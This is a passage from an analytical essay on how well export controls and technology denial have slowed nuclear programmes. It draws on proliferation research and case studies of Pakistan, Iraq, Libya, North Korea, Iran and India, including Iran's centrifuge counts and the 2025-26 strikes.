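In the same model, domestic industry mattered more than foreign help. Countries that made their own steel and had a large electricity supply were about 30 times as likely to acquire weapons as similar countries below that level. Kroenig thinks both results support the view that the ability to build a bomb matters more than the wish to have one. The industrial result also fits Kemp's argument, because a country with enough industry can supply itself, and more countries have reached that level over the decades.

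### Civil programmes, missing experience and bad management

Kroenig left ordinary civil help out of his measure, but other researchers think it matters too. Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist, argued in 2009 that reactors, training and other peaceful assistance make a country more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if it faces military threats, because they provide trained people and lower the expected cost of a bomb. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, agrees that civil programmes raise a country's technical capacity but thinks the link to weapons is overstated, because a country with power reactors attracts more scrutiny and has more to lose if its suppliers cut it off. Refusing civil trade could therefore remove a source of skills but also give up some of the leverage that discourages countries from using those skills for weapons.

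Alexander Montgomery argued in 2005 that countries receiving nuclear help, such as designs and parts, would still struggle without tacit knowledge, the practical skill that engineers acquire by doing the work and cannot easily write down. He later argued that assistance can even hold a programme back. A government that buys a complicated foreign design may spend years trying to make it work instead of training engineers on something simpler.

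Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, mostly blames management. He counts seventeen serious nuclear weapons projects, meaning those that top political leaders had clearly ordered to produce a bomb.

| Projects started | Number | Succeeded | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | About 7 years |
| From 1970 on | 10 | 3 | About 17 years |

Later projects took longer even though more information and equipment were available, which suggests that access to technology was not the main obstacle. Money does not explain the slowdown either, since the countries that failed were on average richer at the start than those that succeeded. Hymans argues that projects slowed because most of the later ones took place in states where a ruler could easily overrule scientists, reward loyalty over competence and demand the impossible. In his view, foreign help can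 greatly benefit a well-run project but does little for a badly run one and may even delay it.

He gives export controls little credit, because they were weak until the early 1990s and the slowdown began well before that. This is reasonable, but controls may still have contributed. The allied secrecy agreement dates from 1960 and the first Suppliers Group guidelines from 1978, and even a weak control may hurt a badly organised programme that cannot find a way around it. The average of 17 years is also based on only three successes.

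Training abroad does not always help a weapons programme. Hymans writes that Yugoslavia sent many young scientists to Western nuclear laboratories in the 1950s. Thousands of Yugoslav scientists and engineers later emigrated, and some of those who stayed worked against the government's plans for a bomb.

### Where the findings conflict

Most of these results are compatible, because the researchers measured different things. Kemp asked whether a country can build a working centrifuge without foreign help. Kroenig asked whether help makes a country more likely to get a bomb in a given year, which is largely a question about speed. A country may be able to build centrifuges alone but build them sooner with help. In 1964, Union Carbide's engineers estimated that an industrial country would need eight years alone and five with knowledge of American work.

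Developing the centrifuge takes up only a small part of the time needed for a weapons project. Kemp's average of 25 months is about an eighth of the 17-year average that Hymans found for successful projects since 1970, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different groups of countries. If denial doubled the time needed to develop the centrifuge, and no other work could go on in the meantime, it would add only about two years. To cause a much longer delay, denial would also have to slow the building of the plant or the weapon.

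The researchers also looked at different countries. Albright, Stricker and Wood (2013), in *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade*, write that roughly two dozen countries sought or obtained nuclear weapons over the previous fifty years, and that almost all of them depended on foreign supplies in important ways. But many of the countries in Kemp's survey never tried to build a bomb. So it may be true both that most centrifuge programmes were home-grown and that most weapons programmes relied on imports. An industrial democracy can take its time and work openly, while a government seeking a bomb is often in a hurry and short of engineers.

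Sources disagree about what the second group could have done alone. Kemp says that China, Pakistan, India, Iran, South Africa and Brazil all had centrifuge programmes before they received help, and that these had already succeeded or almost certainly would have without it. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a summary of a presentation, says that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges themselves. For countries that wanted weapons, the best available evidence is how individual programmes used what they bought.

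### Pakistan

In 1975 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch centrifuge contractor, stole designs and lists of suppliers and took them back to Pakistan. The country bought dual-use equipment through secret purchasing networks and built an enrichment plant at Kahuta. Kemp's chapter cites an estimate that by around 1983, about eight years after the theft, the plant could make enough material for one bomb every two years. Kroenig dates Pakistan's first assembled weapon to 1990, fifteen years after the theft. Pakistan carried out its first nuclear tests in 1998.

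Kemp believes the theft probably slowed Pakistan down. The stolen design was advanced, difficult to make and incomplete. The engineers had to accept compromises, and their machine performed worse than the simple ones that independent programmes usually built. He bases this on histories of the programme and on statements by its former head and its chief scientist. If Pakistan had matched his average of 25 months for a simple machine, it would have had one by about 1977. But that average comes largely from richer countries. Union Carbide had estimated that an intermediate country would need seven years with outside knowledge and nine without. Pakistan's eight years do not look especially slow by comparison, since its industrial base was much weaker than Brazil's.

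However much the stolen design helped, Pakistan had other help that almost certainly saved time. From 1981 to 1986, according to Kroenig, China supplied highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design, and its technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was fully working. A first bomb needs a certain amount of enriched uranium, so any that a country is given reduces the amount it must make itself.

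Western governments discovered Pakistan's programme early and used what they knew to obstruct its purchases. Kemp thinks this caused some delay, but does not say how much. The National Security Archive describes the American effort as half-hearted and attributes this to other Cold War priorities in the region. Pakistan's success is therefore fairly good evidence that weak controls do not stop a determined buyer, but we can infer little from it about strict controls.

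### Iraq

Iraq's secret programme began after Israel bombed its unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981. Over the next ten years its scientists tried centrifuges and several other enrichment methods before settling on electromagnetic separation, which the Manhattan Project had used. The United States had long since abandoned the method as too expensive and published much of the research. Suppliers gave little thought to controlling the equipment because nobody expected a country to use such an old process. Iraq could therefore pursue it without access to the newest technology, but it required a great deal of money and labour.

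In the late 1980s, experienced German engineers began helping Iraq with centrifuges. Kemp counts Iraq and South Africa as the only two cases in which private foreign help was technically sound and came early enough to bring a useful centrifuge capability closer. Hymans, by contrast, describes Iraq's programme as hopelessly dependent on unreliable and exploitative suppliers, and its scientists as demoralised by a distrustful leadership. Both may be right, since sound advice on centrifuges would not have fixed the way the programme was run.

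By 1991 Iraq had made only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. The International Atomic Energy Agency later judged that, without interference, Iraq might have had a bomb made from its own material by 1994 at the earliest, 13 years after the programme started. Hymans considers even this too generous. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme before anyone could test that estimate. It is impossible to say how much of the delay was due to denied imports, though the share cannot have been very large if Iraq was able to buy so much.

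### Libya

Libya had the best access to foreign parts and achieved the least. Its own early attempts to build centrifuges failed, in Kemp's view because the government could not organise a stable development programme. In 1997 it bought a complete set of equipment for an industrial-scale plant from Khan's network, and it later received his weapon design. In 2003 Muammar Gaddafi gave up the programme, and the inspectors who came to remove the equipment found much of it still in its packing crates.

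Libya needed engineers far more than it needed parts, so stopping the deliveries would not have delayed a bomb by much. The controls may still have helped indirectly, because Libya could not make the parts itself and had to deal with suppliers whom American and British intelligence services were watching. Kemp's chapter cites an official American review which found that a disproportionate amount of US intelligence on Libya concerned its purchases, and that little was known about work inside the country. Even so, the programme had escaped detection for about 16 years. A country that makes its own parts reveals much less, and Kemp warns that shutting down the smugglers could push future programmes to make their own.

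### North Korea

North Korea's first bombs used plutonium, which it made in a home-built reactor, so denying it centrifuge parts could not have delayed its first nuclear test in 2006, though it may have limited the growth of its arsenal since then. Kroenig dates Pakistani help with enrichment to 1997, and North Korea bought centrifuge-related materials abroad in the following years. American intelligence agencies saw some of these purchases but could not confirm that an enrichment programme existed. In November 2010, 13 years after the first known help, North Korean officials showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a working centrifuge hall at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear site.

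In September 2013 Kemp and Joshua Pollack, an American arms control analyst, argued at a conference in Seoul that North Korea had learned to make the main centrifuge parts at home, probably by 2009. They inferred this from North Korean scientific publications, state media and the country's known foreign purchases. If they were right, further sanctions on parts could do little to slow new plants, and foreign intelligence services could no longer estimate the programme's size from what it bought. Two months earlier, Albright and colleagues had expected North Korea to maintain or improve its arsenal through illicit trade. The two views differ less than they seem to, because a programme can make its own basic parts and still prefer to buy better ones.

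Later developments favour Kemp and Pollack. North Korea enlarged the Yongbyon hall in 2013, and analysts identified a second suspected plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang, in 2018. State media published photographs of Kim Jong Un among rows of centrifuges in September 2024. In June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported a new building at Yongbyon that resembled the Kangson plant, and in September 2025 South Korea's unification minister said North Korea was enriching uranium at four sites. North Korea added this capacity under some of the strictest trade sanctions in the world. Nobody outside the country knows how many foreign parts the newer plants contain, or how much bigger they would be if it could buy freely. But if North Korea could make the main parts by 2009, refusing to sell them was most useful from 1997 to 2009, while Western governments were still unsure that it had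 an enrichment programme.

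## Iran: home-made centrifuges and a stockpile of enriched uranium

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counted Iran's centrifuges several times a year until June 2025, whereas nobody outside North Korea knows how many that country has. Analysts predicted in 2011 that Iran would run short of parts, and the inspectors' counts can be used to check that prediction against what Iran later installed.

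### Eighteen years to a first plant

Iran began its centrifuge programme in 1985, when its technical leader went to Europe to look for suppliers. In 1987 A. Q. Khan's network offered the Iranians more than they were willing to accept. Albright and colleagues think this hesitation contributed significantly to later delays, and that work went much faster in the 1990s once Iran took more of Khan's help. Even so, Iranian engineers did not successfully test a centrifuge until the late 1990s, according to The Iran Primer's *Iran's Centrifuges*. A pilot plant opened at Natanz, in central Iran, in October 2003, and the main plant there began production in February 2007.

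The programmes in Kemp's survey took an average of 25 months to develop a basic centrifuge, while Iran took more than a decade. UN sanctions cannot explain the delay, because they began only in December 2006. Inexperience explains some of it. Albright and colleagues report that technicians at Natanz tracked mud into the plant and handled centrifuge parts with bare hands, which left corrosive residues on the parts.

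Khan sold Iran two centrifuge designs. The older one, which Iran called the IR-1, was a copy of the Pakistani machine based on designs he had stolen. Arms Control Today dates its transfer to the 1980s and 1990s. The IR-1 broke down often and needed maraging steel, a very strong alloy that Iran had trouble making in the right form. Most programmes in Kemp's survey had started with simpler machines of their own. By copying a bought design, Iran may have created an avoidable need for imports.

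### The shortages that analysts predicted

The UN Security Council passed binding resolutions against Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, 2007, 2008 and 2010. They barred countries from supplying Iran with goods for enrichment, and the United States, the European Union and others added their own restrictions. In 2011 a UN panel of experts listed ten "choke point items" that Iran's enrichment work depended on. Arms Control Today's *Sanctions Seen Slowing Iran Nuclear Work* notes that international controls did not cover all ten. The UN Panel of Experts (2012) found that sanctions were slowing Iran's purchases of some critical items, but that enrichment was continuing.

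The most detailed argument that Iran faced a shortage came from two October 2011 reports by David Albright and Christina Walrond, of the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington. In *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, they cited experts close to the IAEA who said a lack of maraging steel was "sharply limiting" how many IR-1s Iran could make. They thought it very unlikely that Iran would ever build tens of thousands.

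The other report, *Iran's Advanced Centrifuges* (2011), covered the newer machines that Iran had developed from Khan's second design. Each was likely to do the work of four or five IR-1s. The newer machines needed high-quality carbon fibre, which foreign governments had repeatedly stopped Iran from buying. In August 2011 Iran announced that it was making its own, but Albright and Walrond judged the home-made fibre too poor for centrifuges. Iran was also trying to replace some steel parts with weaker aluminium ones, which made little engineering sense unless steel was scarce.

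They did not know how much fibre Iran had bought before the sanctions tightened. They thought Iran might have enough for a few thousand of the newer machines, but doubted even that. They expected it to start installing up to a thousand in 2012.

### What the inspectors counted

The table gives the number of IR-1s at Natanz and at Fordow, a smaller plant near Qom. Most of the figures come from the IAEA's inspection reports, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2010) and its counterparts for 2009, 2012 and 2013. The 2008 figures are from World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on Iran, Syria*, and those for 2011 are from Albright and Walrond.

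| Date | Installed at Natanz | In use at Natanz | Installed at Fordow |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | About 5,900 | About 3,800 | 0 |
| November 2009 | 8,692 | 3,936 | 0 |
| November 2010 | 8,426 | Up to 4,816 | 0 |
| October 2011 | About 8,000 | About 6,000 | – |
| November 2012 | 10,414 | About 9,200 | 2,784 |
| November 2013 | 15,420 | About 8,900 | 2,710 |

(The 2008 total includes machines that Iran was still installing. The last two figures for machines in use are estimates from the share of machine groups that were running. A dash means no figure.)

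The number of centrifuges at Natanz stopped growing for two years after November 2009, which is consistent with a steel shortage. But the number almost doubled in the two years after Albright and Walrond's warning, and Iran equipped Fordow as well. Iran must have had more steel than they thought, smuggled more in, or learned to make it. Their forecast for the newer machines was more accurate. By November 2013 Iran had installed 1,008 of them in the main plant at Natanz, but none had yet enriched uranium.

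A forecast that Iran would soon run out of uranium also failed. BICOM, a British research group, reported in 2011 that Iran was thought to be close to exhausting its supply. By November 2012, according to the IAEA, Iran had made 550 tonnes of the uranium compound that centrifuges use and had sent only 99 tonnes of it to Natanz.

### Shortage, sabotage, bad machines or choice

Sabotage is the main rival explanation for the two flat years. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, reached Natanz in 2009 and made centrifuges spin at the wrong speeds. Albright and Walrond estimate that it destroyed about 1,000 machines and led Iran to switch off many more. In January 2011, American and Israeli officials said that Iran's progress had slowed. The columnist Doyle McManus (2011) reported that Hillary Clinton, then US Secretary of State, credited the sanctions for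 the slowdown. McManus also pointed to sabotage.

Other researchers doubt that Stuxnet achieved much. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence of its impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and suggested that the worm may even have helped Iran. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) summarises her reasoning that the attack revealed weaknesses Iran could then fix. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, quoted in the Cato Institute's *Cyberwar on Iran Won't Work. Here's Why*, says Stuxnet caused a temporary slowdown at best.

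The machines also performed badly. In the year to August 2011 Iran needed about 5,860 IR-1s to produce what 4,820 would have produced the year before. Albright and Walrond list several possible reasons, including old age, lasting damage from Stuxnet and poor manufacture, and say they cannot separate them using the data. The Iran Primer's *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* blames faulty home-made parts as well as the lack of imported material. These last two causes overlap, because a factory that cannot buy good steel or measuring equipment will make worse parts, and machines that break sooner need more steel for replacements.

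By 2013, a lack of centrifuges no longer limited Iran's output. About half of its roughly 19,000 centrifuges were idle, including three-quarters of those at Fordow and all the newer ones in the main plant at Natanz. Installation then nearly stopped. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted four IR-1s added at Natanz in the three months after Hassan Rouhani became president in August 2013, compared with 1,861 in an earlier quarter. A new shortage would not have begun so suddenly. Nelson (2013), writing in the *Iran Times*, reports that many observers took the halt as a sign that Iran was ready for a deal.

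Mohammad Javad Zarif, then Iran's foreign minister, often argued that sanctions had been counterproductive because the number of centrifuges grew as sanctions tightened. The number did grow, but that does not show how many centrifuges Iran would have built if it could have bought materials freely.

### The 2015 agreement

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Export controls had limited what Iran could buy, but the agreement limited what it could own and make, so Iran could no longer get around the restrictions through home production.

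Iran kept 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges enriching at Natanz and put most of the others into storage, where the IAEA could monitor them. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to hold no more than 300 kilograms of it. In November 2014 it had held almost 8,300 kilograms enriched to as much as 5%. In return, the other governments lifted many of their sanctions.

Inspectors also monitored the workshops that made the centrifuges' main rotating parts, under an arrangement meant to last 20 years. The IAEA (2014) reported that they were already visiting such workshops under an interim deal. A secret enrichment plant would need thousands of these parts, so inspectors who knew how many Iran was making might notice if some went missing. A programme that makes its own parts no longer leaves a trail of foreign purchases, and this monitoring partly replaced it.

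The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) objected that the cap would let Iran disconnect its surplus centrifuges instead of making it destroy them, and that nobody had tested how long reconnecting them would take. Jenkins, the former British ambassador, by contrast, questioned whether deep cuts were essential. He reasoned that if controls on technology can never be more than a hurdle, Iran's motives and continued inspections might matter more than whether it ran 9,000 centrifuges or fewer.

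It is also unclear what persuaded Iran to sign. The financial and oil sanctions did far more damage to its economy than the ban on centrifuge materials. An article republished by Harvard's Belfer Center, *Diplomacy and Sanctions, Yes. Left Unspoken on Iran?*, reports that many of President Obama's aides believed sabotage also played a critical part in the decision.

### Rebuilding after 2018

The United States withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began to exceed them in July 2019. Within 21 months, by April 2021, it was enriching uranium to 60%. It could move this fast partly because its old machines were still in storage, as the critics had warned.

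Sabotage slowed the work again. In July 2020 an explosion wrecked the main building where Iran assembled newer centrifuges, and in April 2021 another attack damaged centrifuges at Natanz. The number running at Natanz had almost fully recovered within months, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021). The newer centrifuges took longer. An Iranian law called for 1,000 of one advanced type by late 2021, and the institute's *Video Walk Through of Iran's New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center* (2022) reports that Iran missed the deadline.

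Iran was expanding quickly by autumn 2022. It was planning 15 groups of one newer centrifuge model at Natanz, according to an IAEA document seen by Reuters and reported by The Jerusalem Post. It had installed only six there in 2013, so the old machines in storage could not have filled all 15. Special steel still seems to have been a concern, since Burkhard and Albright, in *Further Indications of Iran's Renewed Interest in Maraging Steel*, found signs that Iran wanted to use it in another model too. By June 2025 Iran had almost 22,000 centrifuges installed, more than in 2013, and many of them were better.

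### The stockpile

Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60% grew even faster than its plants. Iran had 142.1 kilograms in May 2024, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of May 2024 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2024), and 440.9 kilograms when the attacks began in June 2025. No other country without nuclear weapons had enriched uranium to that level. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, but that this did not mean Iran had a weapon.

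Bomb designers usually want uranium enriched to about 90%. Uranium at 60% has already been through nearly all the work of enrichment, because most of that work comes at the beginning, when the plant removes the great bulk of the unwanted isotope. A country that stockpiles 60% uranium can finish enriching it later with fewer machines and in less time. It keeps the benefit of the work thousands of centrifuges have already done, even if an embargo cuts off parts or it loses a plant.

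Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program* (December 2023) called Iran a "nuclear threshold state", able to make several weapons' worth of material with little further enrichment. Iran would still have had to build the weapon. US intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and the Congressional Research Service (2017) notes that officials reaffirmed this several times. James Clapper testified as US director of national intelligence that Iran could eventually produce nuclear weapons, which made "its political will" the central issue (quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation).

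### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. In September 2025 the Institute for Science and International Security (2025) judged that the attacks had destroyed or disabled every installed centrifuge at the three enrichment sites, along with Iran's ability to make new ones. Its analysts reached this conclusion without visiting the sites.

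The attacks also ended the inspections that had revealed so much about the programme. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. A new inspection agreement, signed in Cairo in September 2025, lasted until 20 November, when Iran declared it void. These dates come from the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published in Persian.

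The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and hit more nuclear facilities. Heavy fighting wound down in April, but negotiations over the nuclear programme never got under way. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September and have visited no other nuclear site this year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Iran says it will not let them into the damaged sites until the war has ended for good.

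As a result, the IAEA cannot say where the 440.9 kilograms are or what condition they are in. It also cannot account for another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The Times of Israel quotes Grossi as saying in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that the 60% material was still near Isfahan, where Iran had kept it before the attacks. Satellite pictures show vehicles moving near the tunnels there.

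Iran also told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing started. No inspector has seen it. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*, reports that diplomats suspect it is inside the same tunnel network, but nobody has confirmed its location. Grossi said in autumn 2026 that he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the bombed sites, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), but without inspections that is weak evidence about work underground.

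### How much of the delay came from denied imports

Centrifuge counts allow a rough estimate of the delay during the years of UN sanctions. Iran added about 2,760 centrifuges at Natanz between November 2008 and November 2009. At that pace it would have reached its August 2013 total there in about April 2012, 16 months sooner than it did. Counting the machines at Fordow as well reduces the gap to about four months, and Stuxnet and ordinary breakdowns caused part of that. Iran might have exceeded its 2008–09 pace if it had been able to buy steel freely, so the true delay may be longer, but these numbers give little support for a delay of many years.

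Denial probably did more to hold back the newer centrifuges. Iran had owned the underlying design since the 1990s, and a thousand of these machines could have matched the whole output of Natanz in 2011. Yet Iran had none in production when the 2015 agreement stopped their deployment. Some of the delay came from the difficulty of the machines, but Iran's failed attempts to buy carbon fibre and its awkward redesigns are good evidence that the controls contributed.

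The effect of import controls also depended on what Iran wanted the centrifuges for. The controls helped to keep Iran from running enough of them to fuel a power reactor, but not from running enough to supply a weapon. Iran planned to install 50,000 IR-1s at Natanz, roughly the number needed to keep the Bushehr reactor in fuel, and never came close. Albright and colleagues estimate that 5,000 could in theory enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, and Iran had more than that running by 2011.

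The agreement cut the number of working centrifuges far more than the controls had, and it also cut the stockpile, but both cuts lasted only as long as the governments kept to it. Bombing removed even more machines, but it meant going to war and losing track of the uranium.

Import denial may now matter more than it did in 2013. UN sanctions came back into force on 28 September 2025, as Britain's representative told the Security Council, and Iran would have to re-equip its workshops before it could make centrifuges in large numbers. But Russia and China dispute that the sanctions were validly restored, and either could supply much of what Iran lacks. If Iran can still get to its uranium enriched to 60%, it would also need far fewer centrifuges than it had before.

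## India after 1974: reactors, rocket engines and supercomputers

India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974 and then spent more than thirty years under foreign restrictions on nuclear, space and computer technology. It had to use the same universities and industry to replace very different imports, so its record shows how much the outcome depends on which input is denied. India ended its uranium shortage partly by importing again. For uranium, then, *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (Goswami, 2026) is too generous in arguing that India's scientific base always let it overcome denial, though at high cost and after long delays.

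### Reactors and heavy water

The plutonium in the 1974 device came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had given India. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation after the test. According to Martin's *Canadian Nuclear Cooperation with India & Pakistan*, it formally ended cooperation in May 1976, after talks on stricter inspections failed. The United States had promised the American-built power station at Tarapur 30 years of enriched uranium, but cut the supply after the test. NS Energy notes that France, China and Russia later supplied the station under international inspection.

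Most of India's reactors followed a Canadian design that runs on natural uranium, so they needed no enrichment plant. They needed heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and keeps the nuclear reaction going. The first Canadian-designed power reactor, in Rajasthan, started in 1973, but the second did not start until 1981. The first pair that India counts as its own, at Madras, followed in 1984 and 1986, according to the Embassy of India, Paris. Indian engineers struggled for years to master the design, according to The Tribune, but construction got faster. In the IAEA's *India tables*, one reactor begun in 1984 took more than eight years to reach commercial operation, while another begun in 2002 took five.

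India opened six heavy water plants between 1977 and 1991. The plants could not supply all the new reactors in time, and foreign sellers wanted inspections that India refused. The Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks nuclear trade, reports that a German broker smuggled in enough heavy water to start three large reactors. By 1998 India had so much of its own heavy water that its Atomic Energy Commission approved extra storage for the surplus.

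### The uranium shortage

The Suppliers Group's rules also kept India from importing natural uranium for most of its reactors, as Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *India's Worsening Uranium Shortage* (2007) explains. Those reactors depended on Indian mines, which did not produce enough uranium. The table shows the effect on the capacity factor, which is a plant's output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. The figures up to 2007–08 come from the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's audit, *Management of fuel for Pressurised Heavy Water Reactors* (2008). Later figures come from ministers, as given in an answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, and in Millennium Post's *Capacity utilisation of India's nuke reactors rises to 83 per cent* (2015).

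| Year | Capacity factor | Electricity (billion kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–03 | 80% | 16.8 |
| 2003–04 | 72% | 15.3 |
| 2004–05 | 67% | 14.4 |
| 2005–06 | 64% | 15.5 |
| 2006–07 | 54% | 16.0 |
| 2007–08 | 50% | 14.4 |
| 2008–09 | About 50% | 14.9 |
| 2009–10 | 61% | – |
| 2013–14 | 83% | 35.3 |

(Figures up to 2007–08 cover only the heavy water reactors, and later ones cover all reactors. A dash means no figure.)

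The total capacity of India's heavy water reactors grew by almost half between 2002 and 2007, yet the reactors produced less electricity. The auditors put the lost output over five years at 21.8 billion kilowatt-hours, worth about 60 billion rupees. Another answer to the Lok Sabha shows that some reactors were also closed for repairs. At an 80% capacity factor, the three under refurbishment in 2007–08 would have made up roughly a quarter of that year's shortfall. But closing them left more fuel for the others, so the repairs probably accounted for less than a quarter.

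The Comptroller and Auditor General of India found that the country had enough uranium in the ground. It could not be mined quickly, because a new mine takes 10 to 15 years from first exploration to production. Until the early 1990s, India's reactors took a long time to build and ran poorly, so uranium piled up. Government auditors commented on the cost of holding it, and according to the Department of Atomic Energy, this contributed to the closure of new mining projects. The reactors later improved, and the stockpile ran down.

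In August 2000 a government committee warned that uranium might run short from 2003–04, but the department went ahead with four more reactors. It later told the auditors that the "technology denial regime" had justified this, because a pause in construction would have dispersed its skilled workers. Building its own reactors after losing access to foreign ones therefore made India's uranium shortage worse. Local opposition and slow permits also delayed the best new mines, and in March 2007 more than 93,000 tonnes of ore were waiting to be processed because the mills were too small.

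So India was short of uranium both because bad planning had let mining fall behind demand and because the import ban stopped it from buying the rest abroad. India Environment Portal's *SOS on uranium fuel supply* reports that the head of the state company that ran the reactors said they were working at 48% and publicly urged the government to conclude a nuclear agreement with the United States. In September 2008 the Suppliers Group exempted India from its ban.

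Imported uranium helped quickly. In 2009–10 five reactors using it were running at high capacity, while the other fourteen still relied on Indian fuel. Domestic supply also improved. Ministers told the Lok Sabha that the shortage of Indian uranium reduced generation by 7.7 billion kilowatt-hours in 2009–10 and by 4.3 billion two years later. They credited new mines and mills, but some of the improvement came from switching reactors to imported fuel, so the two effects are hard to separate.

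### Weapons at the expense of electricity

India could have imported fuel much earlier by opening all its reactors to inspection, but it refused because it wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. The shortage therefore affected mainly electricity users. By 1997, India's main fuel factory could make 600 tonnes of reactor fuel a year, three times the 200 tons of uranium that Kurchatov had wanted for the first Soviet bomb. The government controlled both the power and weapons programmes, so it could easily set aside enough for a few weapons.

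India already had enough plutonium for a device in 1974, so the 24 years before it tested weapons again in 1998 cannot be attributed to denial. Denial may have limited the size of the arsenal, because during the shortage every tonne of uranium used for weapons meant less electricity. The 2008 exemption relaxed that limit. Electricity Forum's *Indian government takes steps to get nuclear back on track* reports that fourteen reactors under inspection can use imported uranium, while eight that are not inspected must use Indian fuel. Imports for the fourteen leave more Indian uranium for the eight, and for weapons if the government wants them.

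### How India lost the Russian rocket technology

A cryogenic rocket engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, both of which have to be kept extremely cold. The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) wanted one for the top stage of a new rocket, the GSLV, so that India could launch its own two-tonne communications satellites instead of paying foreign agencies to do it.

ISRO had already passed up several chances. It closed its first cryogenic project in the mid-1970s. According to the Indian magazine Frontline, a French company offered its own engine technology for ten million rupees at about that time, but ISRO declined because it wanted its engineers to concentrate on a different engine. In 1983 a study team delivered 15 volumes on how to build a cryogenic engine at home, but the first money for a laboratory came only in 1986. ISRO then decided to buy the technology, which it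 reckoned would take six years, against 15 for developing an engine alone. Japan refused to sell, talks with the United States failed, and the French price was now a thousand times higher.

In January 1991 the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos agreed to sell India two complete upper stages and the technology to make more. ISRO shelved its own engine, which the government had approved two months earlier. The sale violated the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which the United States and six allies had set up in 1987 to restrict exports of large rockets and their parts. Countries do not use cryogenic engines in ballistic missiles, but American officials worried that the know-how sold with them could have military uses. An ISRO official, S. Chandrashekhar, had foreseen American sanctions and doubted that the Soviet Union could resist the pressure. "But no one in ISRO was willing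 to listen to me," he recalled (quoted in The Week, *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR*, 2026).

On 11 May 1992 the United States imposed two years of trade sanctions on ISRO and Glavkosmos (U.S. State Department, *U.S. Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups*, 1992). In 1993 the United States offered Russia, which had inherited the contract, $400 million of work on the International Space Station and a share of the satellite launch market. Russia cancelled the technology transfer but still sold India seven finished stages for flight and two mock-ups.

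Those seven stages gave ISRO a stockpile while it developed its own engine. They were heavier and less efficient than promised. On its first flight in April 2001, the GSLV carried a satellite of 1.5 tonnes instead of the planned 2.5, according to The Hindu. By January 2014 ISRO had used six of the stages. Frontline counts two of those flights as successes and four as failures, two because of the Russian stage and two because of Indian booster motors. The Hindu counts one of those four, the 2007 flight, as a success. ISRO launched so rarely that it still had one Russian stage left when it finished developing its own engine.

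### Twenty years to an Indian engine

When Russia backed out in 1993, ISRO's chairman said that a rocket with an Indian engine would be ready in about four years. His engineers privately expected to need ten. They began in April 1994 and set out to copy the Russian engine. Frontline's *Russian route* (2014) gives the test record:

- February 2000: the first engine caught fire and was wrecked after about 14 seconds.
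- February 2002: the second engine completed a successful test.
- November 2007: a complete stage fired on the ground for 12 minutes, as long as it would in flight.
- April 2010: the engine failed on its first flight.
- 5 January 2014: the next flight put a satellite of almost two tonnes into orbit.

The Space Review's *GSLV-D5 success* argues that India should have achieved this two decades earlier, and names denial as a major reason for the delay. But before the United States imposed any sanctions, ISRO had already let seven years pass, mostly in indecision, between the study team's report and the Soviet contract. ISRO's engineers expected an engine in about 1997 with Russian technology, and in about 2003 after losing it. By their own forecasts, then, denial delayed the engine by around six years. The other eleven years, from 2003 to 2014, came from difficulties that they had underestimated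 even though they knew the Russians would not teach them.

Denial did cause some of those difficulties. In Frontline's *Will be able to repeat the success* (2014), S. Ramakrishnan, who led the ISRO centre that built the engine, says his team had some Russian drawings but not the reasons behind them. The Russians refused to answer questions about the booster pump, among other parts. That pump caused the 2010 failure when it stopped within two seconds of starting. Better access might have prevented this, though ISRO's investigation did not trace the failure to any unanswered question.

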